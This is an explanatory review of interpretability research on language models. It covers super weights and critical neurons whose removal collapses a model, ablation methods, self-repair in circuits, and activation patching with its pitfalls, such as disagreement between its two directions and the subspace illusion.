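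In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Su and colleagues found that the router gives the three super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token. Removing all three experts eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by about 90% in most layers. They then applied Yu and colleagues' search inside the three experts and found one super weight in each, all writing to channel 940. Removing only those three weights also produced repetitive, uninformative text, so a super expert seems to matter largely because of a single weight inside it.

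The same experts stood out whether the input was English, Chinese, mathematics or code, and in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the three smaller models. However, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, adapted two mixture-of-experts models to classify comments, either by rewriting the prompt or by adding learned vectors to the model's context, without changing the weights. Pruning experts showed that the adapted models depended on some rarely used ones, and that these dependencies differed between adaptation methods. How often the router selects an expert is therefore a poor guide to whether the model needs it, and an expert that the model can do without under one prompt may be needed under another.

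### Critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons without looking for spikes. They define a neuron as a single entry in the output of one of a layer's matrices. A neuron in a down-projection's output corresponds to a whole row of weights, so masking it is a larger change than zeroing a super weight in that row.

In one experiment, researchers took a 30-token passage and added strong random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens. They did this 100 times and ranked every neuron by how much its activation changed on average. They then set neurons to zero in rank order, adding one at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They called the zeroed neurons critical.

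They applied this to 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve reached the threshold with five neurons or fewer, and six of those needed only three. The three highest counts were 23, 28 and 45. Model size made no obvious difference. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the smallest and largest models both needed three neurons, while the 32B model needed 45.

These figures are upper limits, because the search follows a fixed ranking and a different, smaller set of neurons might do the same damage. Qin and colleagues also give the neurons as a share of the total, for example three out of more than 1.1 billion, but the totals look far too high. Their figures imply that Llama-3.2-1B has 62 million neurons. In each of the model's 16 layers, the three feed-forward matrices have 18,432 outputs in total, which makes about 295,000 across all layers. The attention matrices add fewer than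 that.

In most of the models, masking the last neuron in the set does nearly all the damage. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models:

| Neurons masked | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
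| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Giving every token in the Llama 3 vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000, so both damaged models do worse than random guessing. Masking one neuron at a time would have made all four seem unimportant, as with the gate and its backup in the French example.

Some of the other models got much worse but did not collapse. Masking the 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct raised its perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles, from 7.40 to 101. This is a serious increase, but thousands of times smaller than in the small Llama models. When Qin and colleagues raised the threshold from a tenfold to a hundredfold increase, masking 1,000 neurons in this model was not enough to reach it.

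The controls support the main result. Masking up to 1,000 random neurons in each of three models of about 70 billion parameters raised perplexity only gradually. In three small models, masking the 1,000 highest-ranked attention neurons raised perplexity to at most 109. The search also found the same three neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B from 16 texts in five languages.

### Whether critical neurons are a separate discovery

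Qin and colleagues argue that their finding is fundamentally different from the super weight. They automated a search that Yu and colleagues did by reading spikes off a plot, and their tests of combinations are new, but their other arguments are weaker.

Llama-7B produced gibberish without its super weight, although Qin and colleagues claim that removing a super weight only reduces accuracy, unlike masking critical neurons, which destroys language ability. The final scores differ partly because the two groups marked answers differently. Yu and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice tests, which the standard software scores by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, so even a broken model gets some right. Several of Qin and colleagues' tests required a readable answer in a set format, so a model that prints only backslashes scores zero.

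They also claim to have ruled out that critical neurons are simply neurons with extreme values, because the collapse is the same whether the computer stores numbers with 16, 32 or 64 bits. This makes a rounding error very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out extreme values, since a neuron can have an enormous value at any precision.

Su and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B for super weights and found four, which connect one intermediate unit to four output channels. Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning has left super weights in place wherever researchers have checked, so the four neurons may be those four channels. That would help explain the combined effect, because each channel would carry its own spike, and any spike that remained could still dominate the first token's vector. Comparing the coordinates would show whether the neurons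 and channels are the same.

Qin and colleagues also masked neurons in order of activation size, largest first, which should remove spike channels early. However, masking up to 1,000 neurons this way increased perplexity only modestly in the three large models.

But ranking neurons by activation size alone worked very well in another model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that describe images. In one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking five neurons chosen this way in a single type of feed-forward matrix stopped the model from writing anything, for all ten kinds of object they tested. In the best case, four were enough. Damage to the parts that process images made the descriptions less accurate but did not cause a collapse.

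The five neurons were in the gate projection, the matrix labelled A above, which helps to produce the down-projection's input. Qin and colleagues had concluded from three small models that collapse is specific to the down-projection, so this is a counterexample. The super weight account can explain it, because a large weight has no effect if its input is zero. Su and colleagues found two super weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B, both of which take their input from intermediate unit 7890. Silencing that unit would disable both, though it isn't clear whether that unit was among the five neurons.

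LLaVA-1.5-7B adds to the evidence that super weights stay in place during further training. Its language model descends from Llama 2 7B, and one of its two super weights has the same coordinates that Yu and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B. That weight remained a super weight after training on conversations and then on images.

The second image model, InstructBLIP, seemed much harder to break. Lu and colleagues had to mask between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object in the picture. But they ranked its neurons by a different formula, which also accounted for how sensitive the model's error was to each neuron. InstructBLIP's language model descends from the first generation of Llama, which could be broken by removing one weight. InstructBLIP may therefore have critical neurons that the ranking missed, which could explain the high count.

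In at least some models, critical neurons are probably the same phenomenon as super weights, observed at the output of the matrix. The evidence is not strong enough to extend this to all 21 models.

### Whether newer models are less fragile

Removing one weight was enough to break Llama-7B, from early 2023. Llama-3.2-1B, from September 2024, withstands the loss of any three of its four critical neurons, but not the loss of all four. That is still a tiny set, and a single forward pass is enough to find the four super weights.

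Other comparisons show no clear trend. All the Qwen2.5 models came out in the same month, yet some needed three neurons and one needed 45. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2025, depends on three experts and apparently on three weights inside them. The number can also change with further training. When DeepSeek trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 to make its own 70B Llama model, the count fell from seven neurons to three. However, Qin and colleagues found that the seven neurons from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were also critical in two earlier 70B Llama models.

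Changes to the architecture seem more promising than age. Su and colleagues review several designs that let an attention head contribute little or nothing without having to attend to the first token. In one, Alibaba's Qwen team added a learned gate to each head's output, which removed both massive activations and attention sinks. If super weights matter because they create massive activations, a model trained this way should not need them. This still needs to be tested by removal, since a model without massive activations could depend just as heavily on some other small part.

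Aleksandrov and colleagues used the newest model in any of these experiments, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Removing a component requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can't run the same tests on the leading closed models.

### What a collapse does and doesn't establish

Each of these parts is a support component, so removing it gives strong evidence that the model needs it, but no evidence that it selects a behaviour. When Qin and colleagues masked seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model answered every sample question with a string of slashes or backslashes. It would presumably answer a dangerous request the same way. A researcher who counted only refusals would conclude that the seven neurons were necessary for refusing, and would miss that the model could no longer name the capital of France either.

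It is possible to go further and ask what later layers need from these neurons. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the critical neurons by various factors instead of only zeroing them, and measured perplexity on WikiText-103:

| Multiplier | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (7 neurons) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
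| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

They ran this test to confirm that zeroing does the most damage, but the results for negative multipliers are more informative. If the neurons carried a signal such as "answer" or "refuse", reversing its sign should do at least as much harm as zeroing it. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reversing the sign raised perplexity about fivefold, while zeroing the activations raised it nearly 700,000-fold. Later layers seem to depend much more on these channels having large values than on the sign of those values.

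Normalisation is a plausible reason, because a large value of either sign shrinks all the other channels. In the earlier first-token example, removing the spikes would make the ordinary values about 17 times larger than those the later blocks encountered in training. The blocks would then malfunction even if the spikes had never carried any information about the task. But this doesn't explain why both models failed with spikes at 0.3 of their usual size, which should still dominate the vector.

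With these neurons at half strength, both models still predicted text almost normally. Half strength is therefore better than zero for testing whether the neurons also influence a particular behaviour, because the model can still answer and a change in one behaviour would stand out from the others. Qin and colleagues reported only perplexity for these intermediate settings.

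## Removal experiments: parts that one behaviour depends on

To study a single behaviour, researchers have to remove a component without breaking the rest of the model. A model that prints only backslashes after the removal has lost every behaviour, including those the researchers wanted to keep. Whether the rest of the model keeps working depends partly on what they replace the component with.

### What replaces a removed component

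There are four common replacements:

- *Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses its output on another input, usually a similar one with a different correct answer.
- *Optimal ablation*, which Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in 2024, uses whichever constant gives the model the lowest error.

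Suppose an attention head writes a single number to the residual stream, and this number is 9, 10 and 14 on three prompts. On each prompt, the model's error rises by one for every unit the number is moved up or down.

| Ablation | Values written | Rise in error on each prompt | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 10, 14 | 11 |
| Resample (each prompt gets the next one's value) | 10, 14, 9 | 1, 4, 5 | 3.33 |
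| Mean | 11, 11, 11 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| Optimal | 10, 10, 10 | 1, 0, 4 | 1.67 |

The head writes at least 9 on every prompt. Zero ablation removes this constant as well as the variation between prompts, and most of the damage comes from losing the constant. The other methods keep the head near its usual level, so they mainly measure the effect of losing the variation, which is the only part that can distinguish one prompt from another.

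Zero is also well outside the head's normal range of 9 to 14. Later layers never received such a value during training, so in a real network they could respond in a much less orderly way than in this example. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses mean ablation for this reason. A head's average output acts as a fixed offset that later layers are adjusted to, so removing it can make the head seem more important than it is.

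Mean ablation can also give the network a value it never encounters. For example, a gate that always outputs either 0 or 1 might have a mean of 0.5. Resampling preserves whatever the two inputs have in common, so swapping one French prompt for another would leave a gate for French switched on. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, so it gives a cautious estimate of importance.

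In at least one large comparison, the choice between zero and the mean hardly mattered. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed groups of heads and feed-forward blocks by both methods and measured the loss of accuracy on six tasks. The losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For groups of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they chose the neurons. These groups were often large enough that removing them by either method did serious damage, so the result may not apply to single heads.

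### Self-repair and the indirect-object circuit

Removing a component can also understate its importance, because other components may make up for the loss. The classic example comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the library, and Tom handed a book to". The correct completion is "Anna", the indirect object.

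They traced this behaviour to a circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour) of about two dozen attention heads. Some heads detect that Tom's name appears twice. The S-inhibition heads use this information to steer a third group, the name movers, away from Tom, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The name movers are carriers, while the S-inhibition heads are closer to gates because they change what the name movers do.

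When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the model still usually found the right name. Other heads, which normally contributed little to the answer, copied it instead. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

Two later studies found self-repair outside this circuit. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a larger model and found that later layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed individual heads from models of several families as the models processed ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the removed head's effect.

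Rushing and Nanda also found that some of the repair came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head can shorten the final vector, and rescaling it to the standard length then enlarges the contributions of all the other components. A model can therefore partly compensate for a missing head without a dedicated backup.

These results are old, and the models were small by current standards. But the problem they raised still affects how researchers interpret a removal that does little damage.

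### Compensation for missing induction heads

Wang measured compensation in a different behaviour, copying from earlier in the prompt. Induction heads do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it. Wang gave models 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens, because a model can predict random tokens only when it has an earlier copy to use. In GPT-2 small, the average loss fell from 12.61 on the first half to 0.21 on the second, and this drop measures how much the model gains from copying.

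Wang used only the models' weights to score how strongly each head's output could influence later heads, and to divide the heads into closely connected groups. In each model, one group contained at least three of the five heads that behaved most like induction heads. The table gives the percentage of the copying gain lost when Wang mean-ablated those five heads, the rest of the group, or the whole group. The random heads come from outside the group.

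| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads | Rest of group | Whole group | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

Figures above 100% mean that the repeated half became harder to predict than the first. In a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads eliminated 63.5% of the gain, so its results are weak evidence about any particular group of heads.

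The most striking case is GPT-2 medium, where the five heads that behave most like induction heads have a necessity of only 0.047. Copying still depends on these heads, and the score is low partly because of the scale. Removing them raised the loss on the repeated half from 0.20 to 0.62, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 82% to 54%. That is a substantial change in behaviour, but it is small on a scale that runs to more than 12.

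Wang infers compensation from how the losses combine, but doesn't show that the remaining heads become more active when the five are missing. The remaining heads may have been copying all along. In either case, removing only the five heads would understate their role, but it is self-repair in the strict sense only if the remaining heads become more active.

### Whether a task's circuit is specific to the task

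Li and Subramani tested whether removing the circuit for one task leaves other tasks intact. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, finding the indirect object, a multiple-choice test on the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of science questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every component's contribution to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept on at least half of its prompts. They did this once for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and again for individual neurons. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. The table gives results for their main method of estimating contributions.

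| | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy lost beyond that from random removal, as a share of the original | 56% | 49% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks are much the same from prompt to prompt, and removing one does far more damage than removing random components. But the circuits don't seem specific to one task. Removing the addition circuit, for example, is about as bad for answering science questions as removing the science circuit. On average, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of all the components that appeared in either.

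This overlap is less surprising given how large the circuits are. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 feed-forward blocks, and its addition circuit appears to contain all of them. Removing them all would presumably ruin any task. The random control also couldn't have worked as intended. Li and Subramani drew it from outside the circuit and meant it to have the same mix of heads and feed-forward blocks, but no feed-forward blocks were left to draw. The 56% in the second row is therefore probably too high. The comparison between tasks is not affected because it doesn't use this control.

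A stricter test produced similar results. Li and Subramani kept only components that appeared in the circuit for every prompt, then separated those that two tasks shared from those that belonged to only one. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

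In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where the three heads attended from the last position of the prompt. One, in layer 4, placed 76% of its attention on the first token and 10% on the body of the prompt, so it behaves as an attention sink. Another, in layer 15, placed 74% on the body, much of it on digits in addition problems and names in the indirect-object task. The third, in layer 9, divided its attention about equally between the first token and the body. None of these patterns is specific to one task, which suggests that the heads have general-purpose roles. But the researchers didn't remove the three heads individually, so it isn't known how much any task depends on them.

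Circuits made of neurons were more specific. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, the circuit for the challenging science questions had about 170 of the model's 239,616 neurons. The colour and science tasks lost between 55% and 72% of their accuracy when their own circuit was removed, and between 26% and 31% when another task's circuit was removed. The science result is more impressive because most of the other circuits were much larger. The colour circuit had nearly 6,900 neurons, so its greater effect on its own task is weaker evidence of specificity.

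The disadvantage is that few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. In the indirect-object task, for example, removing the neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features, which are directions that a separate network learns to break activations into simpler parts. Removing the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A circuit averaged over many prompts can therefore leave out the components that matter most on each prompt.

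The results also depend on how researchers estimate each component's contribution. With a second method, the gap for heads and feed-forward blocks was 5.4 points instead of 0.7. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods shared only 23% of their combined components, which is less than the overlap between the main method's circuits for two different tasks.

### The synergistic core

Another way to choose what to remove is to look at how components work together. If two people each know half of the combination to a safe, the information needed to open it is synergistic, because it takes both of them to supply it. If each knows the whole combination, the information is redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*.

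The researchers recorded the size of each attention head's output while a model wrote 100-token answers to varied prompts. The current activity of a pair of heads gives information about the pair's next activity. For each pair, they estimated how much of this information is synergistic and how much is redundant, then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. In the DeepSeek model, they did the same with experts. The most synergistic components, which they call the synergistic core, were in the middle layers. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

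They ran two removal experiments:

- They disabled components one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. The synergistic order changed them more.
- They added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads, the most redundant heads, or a random selection. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell most with the synergistic heads and least with the redundant ones.

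The redundant heads are a useful control because they show that disturbing an organised group of heads isn't enough by itself to produce the larger effect. But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't mention matching the groups by layer. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so some of the difference could come from their position. Disturbing random heads from the same layers would have tested this.

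One would also expect these results if the core were a collection of support components. A quarter of all heads is not a small part. The experiments measured general output and mathematical ability, but didn't test whether damaging the core could stop one behaviour while leaving the rest intact.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half improved the model more than training the redundant half or a random half. The choice of half made no significant difference with supervised training on worked solutions. The reinforcement learning result is evidence that the ranking captures something relevant to learning, but they tested only one model.

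### The two errors of removal

Removing one component at a time can miss a gate that has a backup, as in the French example. Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2 small. One head in layer 4 attends to the previous token, and induction heads need that information. By Wang's measure, it is also the head best placed to influence where all five induction heads attend. Yet removing it reduced the copying gain by only 1.9%.

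Removing the group's other 24 non-induction heads caused a 13.5% drop, which is not clearly more than chance, since removing one of the five random sets of 24 heads caused a 36.1% drop. But removing the 24 non-induction heads together with the layer 4 head caused a 72.9% drop, nearly five times the sum of the separate drops. Most likely, some of the 24 can supply the same information as the layer 4 head. Joint removal exposes this kind of error, although here it doesn't identify which heads are the backups.

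The opposite error is to mistake a support component for a gate. Wang also used the weights to choose two directions in the residual stream that carry information about position, and deleted them at the input to every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, this eliminated 89.5% of the copying gain, while deleting two random directions eliminated 0.2%. On these figures alone, the two directions look like a strong candidate for a gate.

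However, the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000. Wang calls the directions "induction-critical", and copying does depend on them, but so does almost everything else the model does. The directions may still matter more to copying than to other behaviour, because deleting the two channels with the largest activations raised the loss on ordinary text by almost as much (8.4) but destroyed only 36.5% of the copying gain. But a difference in degree is not enough to make the directions a gate.

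A random control can't expose this error, because damaging a support component does much more harm than damaging random parts of the same size. Measuring unrelated behaviour after the same removal does expose it. Li and Subramani's comparison between tasks is a version of this control, and their circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks failed it after doing well against random removal. By the same standard, the group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small does much better than the two directions. Removing the heads destroyed 94.7% of the copying gain but multiplied perplexity on ordinary text by only about 1.7, and some of that increase is expected because ordinary text also contains repetition.

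Removing several components at once can catch backups that single removals miss, but it also tends to cause more general damage, which makes the other error more likely. In GPT-2 large, removing the group of 184 heads increased perplexity on ordinary text about 120-fold. Removing components together also becomes impractical without a good guess about which ones belong together. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Li and Subramani used, has 1,152 attention heads, which form about 663,000 pairs and 254 million groups of three.

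## Swap experiments: activation patching step by step

Removing a component can show that a model needs it, but not what information it supplies. Activation patching is more precise. It inserts an activation recorded on one input into the model's run on another. If the two inputs differ only in the landmark they mention, any shift in the output towards the first input's answer comes from information about the landmark.

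### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Paris" and "Rome". A full experiment has six steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the respect of interest, and a score that separates their answers. Here the score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".
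2. Run the model on both inputs, and record the scores and the activations of the components to be tested.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but insert one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the score has moved towards the Eiffel Tower score.
5. Repeat in the opposite direction, inserting the component's Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run.
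6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other components.

Suppose the score is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −2 on the Colosseum prompt, a gap of 6. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Inserting one head's Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run raises the score from −2 to 1, which restores half of the gap. In the opposite direction, inserting its Colosseum activation lowers the score from 4 to 2.5, which removes a quarter of the gap. The head's two scores are therefore:

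sufficiency = (patched Colosseum − Colosseum) / (Eiffel − Colosseum) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

necessity = (Eiffel − patched Eiffel) / (Eiffel − Colosseum) = (4 − 2.5) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.25

These are the formulas from the start of the report. In the necessity test, the replacement is the component's value on the matched input. Researchers often call the sufficiency test "denoising" and the necessity test "noising".

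Swaps also avoid some of the unnatural values that zero and mean ablation can produce, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites as an advantage. But the inserted activation and the rest of the run may still form a combination that no single input would produce.

### Why the two directions can disagree

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the two directions of patching find different kinds of parts. In the earlier smoke detector example, if both detectors have to sense smoke, giving one of them its smoke reading in clear air does nothing, but giving either one its clear-air reading in a smoky room silences the alarm. If either detector is enough, the first swap sets off the alarm and the second does nothing.

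| Arrangement | Sufficiency test, one part at a time | Necessity test, one part at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts required | Finds neither | Finds both |
| Either part enough | Finds both | Finds neither |

If components simply added their contributions to the score, the two directions would always agree, because each swap would change the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two inputs. Khemais showed that a component in such a network can be sufficient under patching but not necessary under ablation, even when no other component acts as a backup. This mismatch disappears when both tests are swaps. If the two swap scores still differ, the component's effect must depend on the rest of the network, as a gate's effect does.

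Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this dependence an interaction in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They calculate it as the necessity swap's effect minus the sufficiency swap's effect. For the invented head, this is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. An interaction is typically negative when other components can do part of the same job, and positive when the component needs others to be active too.

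They measured both effects for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. The second prompt in each pair did not repeat any name. One name mover had the largest sufficiency effect, 2.58, but its necessity effect was only 0.29, which ranked 12th. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th for sufficiency, but between 15th and 128th for necessity.

By contrast, all nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position were among the top 26 heads for necessity, but only one was among the top 26 for sufficiency. The S-inhibition heads, the more gate-like part of the circuit, also had sufficiency effects close to zero. A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test would have missed most of these heads.

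A negative interaction suggests that a head has some kind of backup, but doesn't identify it. Three of the four backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they don't seem to be substitutes for the name movers in particular. The fourth head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the name movers.

Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the activations of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

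A high sufficiency score doesn't necessarily identify where the model determines its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Inserting the head's activation alone doesn't restore the answer, but inserting the neuron's does, because the neuron's activation already reflects everything the earlier layers did. The later a component is, the more likely it is to be sufficient for this reason alone.

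### Choosing the matched input and the score

The choice of the second input determines what a swap can find. Researchers can pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to locate components that deal with the landmark, or with an Italian translation to locate components that deal with the language of the prompt. Neither pair can reveal a component that behaves the same way on both inputs, however important it is. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

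The two directions agree more closely when the inputs are very similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by sufficiency and by necessity. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.92 when the prompts exchanged two names, but 0.51 when the second prompt had no repeated name. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with no repeated name was 0.15.

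However, similar inputs can also hide parts of a circuit. If both prompts contain a repeated name, a head that detects repetition does much the same thing in both. None of the circuit's four induction heads would rank in the top 26 for necessity with the exchanged names, but all four do when the second prompt has no repeated name.

For the score, Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer a difference between logits, as in the Paris and Rome example, because components add to logits directly. Probabilities are less suitable because the same change in a logit can affect them very differently. Adding 2 to the logit for "Paris" raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but a probability of 40% to about 83%.

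Accuracy is an even cruder measure, because it records only which answer is more likely. In the invented example, a swap that moves the score from −2 to 1 makes "Paris" more likely than "Rome", so it would seem to restore the behaviour completely, while a swap that moves the score only to −0.1 would seem to do nothing.

But the logit difference can also rise when a swap merely damages the model. If the damage makes the model assign equal probability to "Paris" and "Rome", the score rises from −2 to 0. This gives the component a sufficiency of 0.33, although it supplied no information about Paris. Checking whether the probability of "Paris" itself has risen usually reveals the problem.

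### Path patching

An ordinary swap changes the input to every later component, so it measures a component's effect through all routes combined. Path patching isolates one route. To test the route from component A to component B, researchers change only A's contribution to B's input and record B's output. They then run the model again with that output inserted at B and let the later layers recompute.

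In the earlier French example, path patching would split the gate's total effect of 4.55 into 0.05 by the direct route to the output and 1.5 through each of the three later heads. A gate should have a small direct effect and large effects through other components, whereas a carrier's effect should be mostly direct.

Zhang and Nanda found that ordinary swaps can miss much of a circuit. They tested GPT-2 small with prompts that exchanged the two names, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the three name movers, and neither of the two heads that detect a repeated name. They concluded that finding the full circuit takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection. Because there are far more routes than components, Heimersheim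 and Nanda recommend starting with coarse swaps and using path patching only later.

### Causal tracing and the editing objection

Activation patching developed from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, exercise might protect the heart partly by lowering blood pressure. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues applied the method to language models to find which components contributed to gender bias. They assumed that components did not interact with the rest of the model, but the later results from GPT-2 contradict this.

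In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of activation patching called causal tracing to study how GPT models recall facts. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", instead of choosing a second prompt. Once the model could no longer give the right answer, they restored activations from the intact run. Restoring early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token did the most to recover the answer, and the researchers concluded that models retrieve facts there.

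Zhang and Nanda repeated the test in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. When they added noise to the subject, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward blocks at a time produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the peak hardly stood out. They suspect noise disrupts how the model normally works. In GPT-2 small, for example, it made a head that normally helps to detect repeated names look harmful. But they don't claim the results from noise are illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks the swaps gave the sharper peak.

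Meng and colleagues had also used their tracing results to decide where to edit a model's weights to change a fact. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit, and found that it does so poorly. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had shown little effect.

The usual reply is that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a particular run, while an edit can override the fact at any point it passes through before the output. This is a good defence of tracing as a way to follow information, but it also means that finding a component that carries a fact doesn't establish that the fact can be changed only there. Zhang and Nanda's results add a second possible explanation, that tracing with noise may exaggerate how concentrated a fact is.

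### The subspace illusion

Researchers can also swap only the part of a component's activation that lies along a single direction. Much of the evidence about refusal concerns such directions. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that this kind of swap can change a model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A component might have two channels. The first is +1 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and −1 for the Colosseum prompt, but no later part of the network uses it. The second can strongly affect the answer, but it is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for both prompts. The component's activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

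Next, we swap only along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The Eiffel Tower activation is further along this direction than the Colosseum activation, so the swap adds 1 to both channels of the Colosseum activation, giving (0, 1). This activates the second channel, which was 0 in both original runs, and the answer changes. The reverse swap turns the Eiffel Tower activation into (0, −1) and pushes the answer the other way. The direction therefore passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests, even though the model was not using it to tell the landmarks apart.

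In a reply published in 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some reasonable explanations, and that the examples from real models largely resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions. The reply casts doubt on how often the problem occurs, but not on whether it can occur. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect, because the search can find mixtures of an unused channel and a dormant one.

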